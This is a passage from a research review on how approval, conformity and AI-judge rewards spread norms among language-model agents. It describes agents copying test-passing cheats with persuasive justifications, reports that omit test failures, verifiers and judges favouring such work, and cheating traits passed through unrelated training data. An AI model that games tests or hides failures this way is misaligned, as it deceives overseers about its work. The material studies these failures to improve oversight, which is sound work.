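A persuasive justification can also make agents more likely to copy a cheat. In one experiment, each agent in a chain learned from the previous agent's passing programs, so only the first saw the original cheater's work. On hard tasks, the early exit became more common along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Programs from the sixth agent in that chain had a much stronger effect on other models than the original cheater's. After a failed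 attempt, Llama 3.3 70B never copied the early exit from Gemma's ten references, but it did so 38% of the time from Gemini's. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 16% to 79%. Both sets of references used the same trick, and all of them had passed. Gemini's code may have differed in other ways, but the new justifications are a likely cause of the increase, since a justification acts as permission by giving the agent a reason to think the trick is legitimate.

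Whether a rare hack spreads along such a chain depends on how often honest code passes. Let x be the small share of hacks among passing programs, and let each agent see k of them. The chance that an agent sees exactly one hack is then about kx. If it copies that hack with probability θ, and agents who see no hack pass with probability u, the next share of hacks is about kxθ/u. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

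R = kθ/u.

With five references and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 if honest agents pass 80% of the time, and the hack dies out. If they pass only 30% of the time, R is 1.67 and the hack spreads. A team is therefore most at risk of adopting a cheat when the honest norm is hardest to satisfy. This matches what Hu and colleagues observed. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks but were too scarce to do so on the hard ones.

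Approval also influenced agents that wrote no code. Hu and colleagues asked separate verifier agents to accept or reject finished programs. Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed the ordinary tests. Agents that assigned tasks often favoured the cheater over an honest version of the same model because the cheater had a better record of passes. Approval can therefore spread a practice before any other agent adopts it, because the cheater gets more of the work and other agents see more of its code.

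### Upvotes on Moltbook

In most of these experiments, agents saw approval of someone else's work, but on Moltbook they receive upvotes on their own posts. If agents seek approval in the everyday sense, their later posts should resemble their earlier ones that got many upvotes.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this by dividing each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. For each group, they measured whether the next group was closer in meaning to the 30% of posts with the best scores and further from the 30% with the worst. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation.

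The real scores did no better than the shuffled ones. On average, the agents moved no closer to their popular posts in meaning or phrasing. Their writing also did not become more similar to posts they had commented on. Li and colleagues describe this as interaction without influence.

The shuffled scores make this a well-controlled test, but Moltbook's votes may have been too sparse for it to detect much. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and downvotes were negligible. The "best" and "worst" posts in a typical group of ten may therefore differ by only a handful of votes. An agent also cannot respond to a score that never enters its context. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the label was in the same file as the code.

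*MoltNet* came to the opposite conclusion from data on the same site. For about 45,000 agents with at least one upvoted post, it measured the share of their posts that came after their most popular one. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% among those with less. The paper also compared posts with each agent's stated persona, the description of its character and interests, and found that 71% of 9,214 agents matched their persona less closely after their most popular post.

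Neither result shows that the votes caused the change. Even if votes had no effect, an agent with few posts would tend to have a low share after its best one. If the top post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected share is (n − 1)/2n. That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 43% for one with seven (the average on the site) and almost 50% for one with hundreds. Agents with more karma probably post more, so post counts alone would explain part of the pattern. Older posts have also had longer to collect votes, which makes an early top post more likely and could push the share above 50%.

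The change in persona has a similar problem. *MoltNet* found that posts and comments drifted away from agents' personas during their first week, whether or not anyone had rewarded them. Also, 57% of all posts in the data were machine-formatted for minting tokens, a third of a million of them on 9 February alone. An agent that started posting these after its most popular post would seem to have abandoned its persona because of the upvotes. A fair test would compare it with similar agents that posted on the same dates but received no votes.

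Some of the behaviour these studies measured may also have been human. In a study of Moltbook's viral stories, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to detect human involvement. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an agent that runs by itself should post at a steady rhythm, while a person who steps in will disturb it. By this measure, only 15.3% of active agents were autonomous and 54.8% showed human influence. An account that posts more after a popular post may therefore be doing so because its owner enjoyed the attention.

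Experiments with artificial feeds avoid this problem, though they test something slightly different: whether votes on an item draw other agents to it. In *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents browsed a Moltbook-like feed of 48 items while the researchers separately varied each item's visible likes and position. Likes could not make up for a poor position. On a real site, votes often determine an item's position, so upvotes may influence agents mainly by changing what they see. Hu and colleagues' task-assigning agents had a similar effect when they gave the cheater more work.

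*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses a design that could answer more of the question. Agents choose and rate items from a catalogue, and their recommendations become the popularity counts that later agents see. Other agents choose without seeing any counts. Because several groups start from the same catalogue, an item's quality cannot explain why it becomes a hit in one group and not in another.

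So far, there is no good evidence from Moltbook that upvotes change what agents do, and only moderate evidence that they don't. The evidence that approval can shift a norm comes from settings like Vaid's, where approval is tied to a task and agents can see it when they choose.

### What "seeking" approval could mean

The agents in these experiments need not want to be liked, although the phrase "seeking approval" suggests that they do. At least three processes could produce the same behaviour.

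An agent may pursue approval as a goal, treating an "accepted" label as the point of the task. This would explain why agents cheated so much after reading a single sentence about how acceptance works, even though it only explained how to get the label and gave no permission to break the rule. It also fits GPT-5.1's behaviour in the fruit vote, where the model sided with the majority much more often once the prompt mentioned a performance evaluation. Such an agent may know that its overseers would object.

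Another agent may be trying to do what its overseers want and treat approval as evidence of what they want. Written rules are often out of date or loosely enforced, so an accepted submission seems to show which rules still apply. To this agent, both the sentence about acceptance and the accepted cheat suggest that what matters is passing the visible tests. The audit should then change the agent's mind, and cheating did fall after the audit. But an agent pursuing approval as a goal might also have stopped cheating, because the audit line mentioned a penalty.

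The third possibility is that the agent continues a pattern. Language models learn to produce text that fits what came before, so a record full of special-cased code makes more such code likely. This would explain why many agents copied unlabeled or mislabeled cheats, and perhaps why they cheated again later in the same conversation. It cannot explain why some agents cheated without seeing one, or why acceptance would weaken a warning.

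The same agent may do all three, but the distinction matters to an overseer choosing a remedy. If agents pursue the label, the label has to become harder to earn dishonestly, and Vaid recommends granting it only after code has passed hidden tests. If they read the label as evidence, telling them clearly that the acceptance was a mistake should help, and this is best done before they copy the cheat. If they continue a pattern, neither measure will be enough while they can still see the cheat. Vaid's experiments changed the labels on rejected cheats but left the code in the record, so it is still unknown whether deleting the code would stop the spread.

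## Whose approval counts: other AIs, humans, superiors and lone dissenters

In most of the coding experiments, an automatic check assigned the label "accepted". Agents in a working team also get verdicts from other agents, from people and from whichever agent hands out the tasks. When an agent leaves out a test failure, two of these sources may object in the same words and still affect the agent differently.

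Social identity theory holds that people think of themselves partly as members of groups, such as a team or a profession, and learn how a member should behave from what other members do and approve of. *Social Identity Self Categorization Communication of Group Norms* (Hogg and Reid, 2006) argues that this accounts well for group norms. If a norm is what "people like us" do, an outsider's disapproval need not count against a behaviour.

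People can favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to Group A or Group B and ask them to divide resources between two other people. Participants know only which group each recipient belongs to, yet they often favour the one from their own.

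Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, studied how group membership affects conformity. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, by Liron Soffer, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Chen Shani, people gave an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group, 8% when it came from another group, and 32% when groups weren't mentioned.

### Seven wrong answers under different labels

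In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues published a similar test of 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks ranged from a text version of Asch's line-comparison test to science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then showed it each of these questions again, along with answers from seven scripted participants, who all chose the same wrong letter without giving a reason. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that letter.

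The models switched 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels. In the other conditions, the team told the model in one sentence which group it belonged to and put a group label on each participant's answer. The team repeated the whole test with an instruction to reason before answering, which lowered the rate for unlabelled participants to 6.7%.

| Groups | Own group wrong | Other group wrong | Own group wrong, with reasoning | Other group wrong, with reasoning |
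|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

Arbitrary group colours made the largest difference. A model in Group Blue was about four times as likely to follow a wrong majority from Group Blue as a wrong majority from Group Green, and swapping the colours gave the same result. People also follow their own group more, but the gap is 12 percentage points for models and 50 for people.

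Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning largely removes the effect of who holds the wrong answer. Their direct comparisons support this only for AIs versus humans, where the remaining difference (8.1% against 7.4%) could easily be chance. Models that reasoned were still significantly more likely to follow their own colour or model family than the other one.

### Do AI agents prefer the approval of other AIs?

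Without reasoning, the gap between 17.4% and 11.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that AI agents care more about one another's approval than about ours.

The models discounted humans less than any other outsiders. Labelling participants "human participant" did not significantly lower conformity below the 13.3% for unlabelled participants, whereas labelling them "Group Green" cut it by two thirds. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may keep them from discounting human opinions as they do those of other outsiders. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were human.

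The labels may also signal competence. An AI assistant could well answer a multiple-choice science question more accurately than an unspecified human participant, so a model might follow the AIs for information without favouring them as fellow AIs. This could explain part of the difference between the AI and human labels, but not the effect of the colours.

Above all, the participants only answered factual questions and did not praise or reject anything the model had done. An agent could trust other AIs on chemistry and still defer to a person on whether it may delete a file.

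Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that human experts influenced models much more than friends did. They gave four models yes-or-no questions about facts, reasoning and ethics, and told them how "friends", "experts" or "other LLMs" had answered. When told that nine experts had given the wrong answer to an ethical question, the models agreed 64% of the time, compared with 39% for nine other LLMs. On the factual and reasoning questions, the rates were 37–39% for experts and about 16% for LLMs. Friends had about as much influence as LLMs on all three types of question. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so the differences between sources are more informative than the rates themselves.

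In a second experiment, the models faced a disagreement between one human and one LLM. They usually kept their original answer, but when they changed it, they moved towards the human in 81–95% of cases if the human was an expert, and in only 28–40% if the human was a friend. A simple preference for other AIs would not explain how often they sided with the expert.

When the prompt states how reliable each source is, the difference between humans and AIs disappears. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had nine models reason through medical, legal and investment decisions with advice from humans and AIs of equal stated accuracy. They estimated how much weight the models gave each adviser, where 1 is the weight that the stated accuracy justifies. The models gave human and AI advisers nearly identical weights, at 0.66 each in the medical task,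 0.71 in the investment task and about 1.55 in the legal task.

The last figure shows that the models relied too heavily on others when the evidence was weakest. Legal advisers were right only 55% of the time, and a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating them as right about 58% of the time. The error per adviser is small, but it adds up when several advisers agree.

A claim to be trustworthy had more effect than being an AI. Soffer and colleagues also described participants as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", or as lacking that credential. When models answered without reasoning and the prompt didn't mention their own status, they followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the majority had the credential and 6.2% if it lacked it. The credential was a phrase in the prompt that the models could not check. A coding agent that can edit its own profile could therefore gain influence over the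 team's norms by describing itself as audited.

### One correct voice

In Asch's experiments, a single confederate who gave the correct answer was enough to make conformity rare. Soffer and colleagues tested this with their models by having one of the seven participants answer correctly. When there were no group labels, average conformity hardly changed (13.3% without the correct answer and 14.1% with it), and five of the 12 models conformed more.

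Large and small models behaved differently, which the average doesn't show. In the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell with each additional correct participant, from 7.1% with none to 1.3% with three. The two smallest models still followed the wrong answer 25% of the time when two participants disagreed with it, and mostly abandoned it only when a majority, four of the seven, gave the correct answer.

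When participants were labelled by group, average conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4% if a participant from the other group gave the correct answer. A correct answer from a participant in the model's own group made no difference. One possible reason is that a single Green participant among six Blues draws attention to the groups, while identical labels do not.

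The most worrying case for oversight is a person who objects to something several AIs have accepted. When one human gave the correct answer and six AI assistants gave a wrong one, the models followed the AIs 20.0% of the time, up from 17.4% without the human. That increase is barely statistically significant, and the team made many such comparisons. When the models used reasoning, the human's correct answer instead lowered conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%. So the experiment gives little reason to expect human objections to backfire with agents that reason, but it also shows that a lone human objection may achieve very little.

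### Bosses and subordinates

Many teams of agents have a hierarchy, with one agent assigning work to the others. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether rank changes how agents respond to one another. Six models played 14 pairs of human roles, such as principal and teacher or lead developer and junior developer. In some conversations, one agent tried to change the other's mind. In others, either the superior or the subordinate made a request that a model is supposed to refuse.

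| Model | Persuasion by subordinate | Persuasion by superior | Compliance with subordinate's unsafe request | Compliance with superior's unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Rank added only two to four percentage points to unsafe compliance, and agents refused a superior at least 88% of the time, so Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* overstates the result when it opens by saying that agents "seem to obey authority". Some of the requests were also mild, such as telling a dirty joke. Vijjini told Science News that the models are copying the dynamics of human conversations. This explanation fits the design well, since an agent playing a teacher may defer to a principal because real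 teachers do.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the extra compliance with superiors is 3.4 points in the paper's main comparison but 1.8 in its comparison of model sizes. The conversations were scored by a GPT-5 judge, which agreed with human annotators in only about four out of five cases. Errors unrelated to rank would make the difference look smaller than it is, but the judge could see which speaker was the superior, so its errors may have depended on rank.

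Vijjini and colleagues also told the agents not to be swayed by rank. GPT-5's compliance with unsafe requests then fell below 0.5% regardless of who asked, but the persuasion rate also fell below 2% for both subordinates and superiors. The instruction did more than remove a bias, because an agent that nobody can persuade will also ignore a colleague with a good argument.

An agent's formal rank may matter less than how firmly it states its position. *Belief in Authority* (2026) describes 12-turn conversations in which agents with expert or admired roles had more influence than agents with formal rank. Their influence came from repeating a clear position while the others were flexible, not from the others rushing to agree. When they stayed neutral, their authority had no effect. A reviewer that never changes its position could influence a team in the same way as the committed agents in the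 naming game, whatever its rank.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin et al., 2026) examines the internals of models that gave up a correct answer to agree with a high-status source. It calls this "knowledge erasure" because the authority signal overwrites the model's internal representation of the correct answer. But reasoning partly reversed the effect, so either some of that knowledge survives or the model can work the answer out again. Either way, an agent that has to reply immediately is more likely to give in to a confident superior than one that has time to think.

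### When each agent knows something different

A dissenter is most valuable when it knows something the others do not. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, while facts held by individual members reveal the right one. A meta-analysis summarised in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups given these tasks spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

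Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents in August 2026. The agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 discussions. For the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

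A group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it, or because the others stick to their consensus after hearing it. Anthropic's success rates do not separate these two failures, but *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) does, using a set of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

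In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts they all share make one town look best, because it has shelter and volunteers, and a hill look worst, because a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Only one agent knows that a dam is about to release water, and only one knows of a large fire. These facts and two other private ones rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the hill is the right choice.

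Li and colleagues then made every agent state everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failures came from agents not sharing what they knew, rather than from groups overriding dissent.

This does not show that a group would listen to an objection raised late. Facts stated in the first round come before a consensus has formed, while an agent objecting in the tenth round has to overturn one. Group size matters too. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although groups of different sizes worked on different tasks.

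Appointing a dissenter can make a group more or less accurate. When one of four agents was told to disagree, GPT-4.1 groups went from 23% correct to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89% to 31%. An agent that objects only because it was told to may have nothing to add, and the disruption can do more harm than good in a group that already shares information well.

A simple procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy rose to 80% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 18 tasks, even though nobody told the agents that they had different information. The procedure made it normal to question the leading option, so no agent had to dissent alone.

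### What a group loses when it ignores dissent

Suppose seven coding agents review one another's reports, and each has a 20% chance of noticing that a report hides a serious test failure. If they notice independently and one objection is enough to trigger a check, the team catches the failure 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). If a check requires at least four objections, the team catches it just 3% of the time, because it ignores nearly everything the agents notice.

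Agents running on the same model will often miss the same failures, so the true figure for the first team would be below 79%. False alarms are also a problem. If each agent wrongly objects to 5% of sound reports, 30% of sound reports will draw an objection from at least one of the seven. It therefore makes sense for a single objection to start a check but not to decide the outcome.

Ignoring dissent does further damage when a norm is drifting. The first agents to object are usually those that still follow the old norm, and their reports may be the only visible examples of it. If they give in, newcomers see a unanimous group and no record that anyone disagreed. The group can no longer correct itself from within. The coding teams where honest warnings failed after the team had accepted a cheat were already close to this point.

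Making agents generally more receptive would create a different problem, because some lone voices are wrong or dishonest. In another of Anthropic's tests, one of four sources lied at a fixed rate, and an agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions with the other sources. The Sonnet models' decisions became much less accurate as that rate rose. An agent that believes every dissenter would do badly in this test, but ignoring all of them would make it do badly on hidden profiles.

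Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this with procedures, such as courts discounting testimony from interested parties but protecting a lone witness. Soffer and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for agents, in which each one commits to a judgement before it sees anyone else's. In a coding team, every reviewer would record its verdict on a report separately, and any objection would stay on record until someone had checked the test. The label on the reviewer could not affect those first verdicts, and any later change would be visible.

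The same reasoning suggests that human overseers should not rely on persuasion at all. A person who posts a correction in the team's chat is one participant among many, and the AI Village agents showed how a group can explain such a correction away. If the overseer can block the change until the agents fix the report, the correction does not depend on how much weight the agents give to a human's opinion.

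## When AI approval becomes the reward

An upvote or an "accepted" label can influence an agent only while it is in the text the agent reads. Vaid's agents carried their cheating to a new problem within one conversation, but a fresh copy of the model would have started without that history. Approval has a more lasting effect when developers train on it, because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that control how every future copy behaves. Approval can also determine which agents stay in use, which changes a group's behaviour even if no agent learns anything.

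### From a verdict to a reward

Developers first trained language models on human approval. People compared answers, and training made the kind they preferred more likely. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) traces the use of AI feedback instead of human preferences to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022.

For sums and code, a program can often check the answer and set the reward. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) explains that this does not work for something like essay feedback, because no single yes-or-no rule captures its quality. Developers can instead give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

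Suppose a coding model writes four reports on the same piece of work, and a judge checks each one against five criteria, such as clarity and completeness. The reports meet 2, 3, 3 and 4 criteria, so their rewards are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO, a common training method described in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), subtracts the group's average (0.6) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.14), which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the text of the last report more likely and that of the first less likely.

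If the judge tends to find reports clearer when they leave out failures, the model will gradually learn to leave them out. It learns this without reading the judge's verdicts, seeing a teammate's example or wanting to please. But a judge that is equally generous to all four reports has no effect on what the model learns, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged.

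This kind of judging is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a demonstration in which a Gemini model's verdicts served as the reward for 50 training steps, at a cost of about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. The judge may also come from the same model family as the model it trains. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a rubric writer and a judge, both built from one Qwen model, that together provide the reward for another Qwen model.

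### Do judges favour their own kind?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. To separate bias from quality, researchers can compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

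The study compares the judges only with other AI judges because doctors had not finished checking the answers. Even so, the eight judges cannot all have ranked their own answers correctly, because those ranks averaged about 3.4, while ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5. A simple count of wins is misleading because Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first most of the time.

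The preference extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models compare answers from those families, with no judge seeing its own text. Judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Controlling for human verdicts did not reduce the effect, but controlling for how predictable the text was to each judge removed 61% of it. Judges may therefore favour their own family largely because its writing is familiar, although this analysis cannot establish the cause.

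AI judges can favor their own work even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs passed particular tests, then compared the answers with the results of running the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing work as that of unrelated models, though such errors were uncommon because it was right in 97% of all cases. On another set of objective criteria, combining judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

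Many of the earlier measurements are open to doubt because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B supported its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but supported other models' wrong answers more often.

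*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But judges rated selections labelled "your own" about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them. In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, naming the models slightly weakened self-preference, possibly because a judge does not always recognise its own model's name.

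These results are stronger evidence that AI judges prefer familiar text than that they prefer text because it is their own. The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured the way models from their own family handled complaints, but GPT-5 showed the weakest preference, after showing the strongest in the programming test.

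A judge's ability to recognise related models matters little for training, because all the attempts in a GRPO group come from the same model and a fixed bonus for being related cancels out. A preference for familiar wording still affects training, because some attempts are more familiar than others. So does a shared mistake, such as when the judge and student both treat a test that passes on the second attempt as not worth reporting.

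### A toy loop with human labels

The trained model may become the next judge. Pombal and colleagues warn that models in such a loop can optimise for their own preferences instead of improving at the task. A simple calculation shows how the bias could build up.

Let b be the number of points by which a judge overrates reports that leave out failures. Each generation learns from the current judge, adds a further bias δ, and then becomes the judge for the next. Human labels make up a share α of the training labels and correct the same share of the bias:

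b′ = (1 − α)(b + δ)

The bias stops changing when b′ = b, which happens at b = (1 − α)δ/α. With δ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, it settles at 0.18, nine times the δ added in each generation. With no human labels (α = 0), it grows by 0.02 per generation without limit.

| Generation | No human labels | 10% human labels | 30% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
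| 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on four assumptions.

The new bias always points the same way, so it adds up to 1 after 50 generations without human labels. If its direction were random, the typical total would be about 0.14.

Each generation also inherits the old bias in full. If it inherited only 90%, the bias would level off at 0.2 even without human labels. But if each generation exaggerated the inherited bias by 20%, the bias would keep growing with a 10% share of human labels, and would level off only if that share exceeded about 17%.

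The human labels are free of the bias. If people also overrated clean reports by 0.1, the bias would settle at 0.28 instead of 0.18.

Finally, the student replaces the judge. If the judge stayed the same, the student could still move closer to that judge's preferences, but the judge's own bias would not grow. Keeping the judge fixed is therefore a partial safeguard, and so is any check that does not come from the models, such as running hidden tests.

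### Traits in unrelated data

Human labels can correct a bias only if it is visible in what people are asked to label. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a bias may not be visible there. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, also preferred owls, although the data never mentioned them. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues recount in *Beyond Owls* (2026).

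*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires much the same shift, so it comes to love cats too. Other models represent cats differently, so the same numbers do not produce that shift in them. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

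Dubiński and colleagues showed that a tendency to cheat can pass this way, as well as harmless preferences. They steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game and had it write number sequences. A student model trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training and at most 7.3% after training on numbers from models not steered to cheat. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

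But the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves them unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without it. Developers cannot rely on this fragility for protection, because low-rank fine-tuning is common and a deployed agent may well keep its training prompt.

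A judge can also pass a trait to a student through its approval, without writing anything for the student to copy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write number sequences, and a judge told to love a certain animal picked the best and worst from each set of five. Training on these choices shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and reversing the labels shifted it away. In some cases the effect grew in a second round. This is the nearest experiment to the toy loop, but the student never became the judge, so it does not test whether bias builds up over generations. The method also isolated the effect of the judge's preference by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, which ordinary training would not do.

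Kim and Choi trained pairs of small student models to write invented words or numbers, using the judges' scores unaltered. Within each pair, each student's judge favored a different animal. In 17 of 46 usable experiments, the students' preferences clearly diverged in the direction of their judges' preferences. The difference vanished when both students received the average of the two judges' scores. The effects were small. In a fairly typical case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the students. Judges told to love being rude or harsh shifted some students' self-descriptions in that direction, but changed their implied choices by at most one percentage point.

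No transfer was detectable when the judge came from another model family. This suggests choosing a judge unrelated to the student, which would also reduce the judge's preference for familiar text. An unrelated judge still has its own quirks, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a judge's average agreement with people can hide them.

Each of Kim and Choi's judges scored text by how likely the judge would have been to write it, a much finer measure than five yes-or-no criteria. The experiments therefore show that a hidden trait can pass through scores, but not that this is common in commercial training.

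### Keeping the approved agents

Approval can change a group's norms even if no model is trained. Suppose 10% of coding agents leave out failures, and their reports pass review 90% of the time, compared with 60% for honest agents. The developer keeps the agents whose reports pass and copies them to refill the team. Each round multiplies the ratio of dishonest to honest agents by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). After five rounds, 46% of the team leaves out failures, and after ten rounds 86% does, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

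An early experiment with selection tested cooperation instead of honesty. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each agent ten units of a resource and paired agents at random. One agent in each pair could give some of its units away, and the other received twice that amount. The best-performing half survived into the next generation, and new agents received strategies passed down from earlier ones. Giving makes the group richer, but an agent that keeps everything ends up with more than one that receives the same donations and gives some away. Generosity can therefore survive only if it brings something in return. Donors could reward it because they saw information about the recipient's reputation.

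Groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended the game with more points on average than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those on GPT-4o. The same selection rule favoured different norms depending on the model. All three models are long out of date, and agents survived based on their points in the game rather than another agent's approval.

In more recent work, Awuni and colleagues compared the average family preference they found in AI judges, 6.7 percentage points, with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a well-known language model ranking. The preference was larger than eight of the nine gaps. This compares only sizes, but it suggests that the choice of judge could decide which of two similar models a developer keeps.

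### Caring about approval itself

So far in this report, approval has shaped behaviour without any agent needing to care about it, but people do seem to care. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, which helped to pass on norms. In late 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposed a mechanism for this called "approval reward".

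Byrnes sees the brain as a learning system with built-in rewards, such as eating when hungry. In *Social drives 1*, he divides the effects of a hypothetical circuit for compassion and spite into four kinds of reward, one of which is approval reward. Approval reward makes other people's good opinion rewarding in itself, as food is. According to *Social drives 2*, it drives behaviour ranging from enforcing norms to seeking status. Byrnes attributes the desire to dominate others mainly to a separate drive.

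Whose approval an agent seeks also matters. A scientist may want the respect of colleagues but not care what astrologers think. If AI agents had a similar drive, it would support human norms only to the extent that they valued their overseers' opinion. An agent that cared mainly about its teammates' approval would have a reason to keep whatever norm the team already had.

Training on a judge's verdicts does not obviously create such a drive. The reward is a score for a piece of text, and a model can learn what scores highly without representing anyone's opinion of it. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about people who want to be liked, so they may imitate approval-seeking when a prompt calls for it, as GPT-5.1 perhaps did in the fruit vote. But behaviour that depends on the prompt is weak evidence of a lasting drive.

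Even a real desire for its overseers' approval would give an agent a reason to hide any failure they are unlikely to discover.

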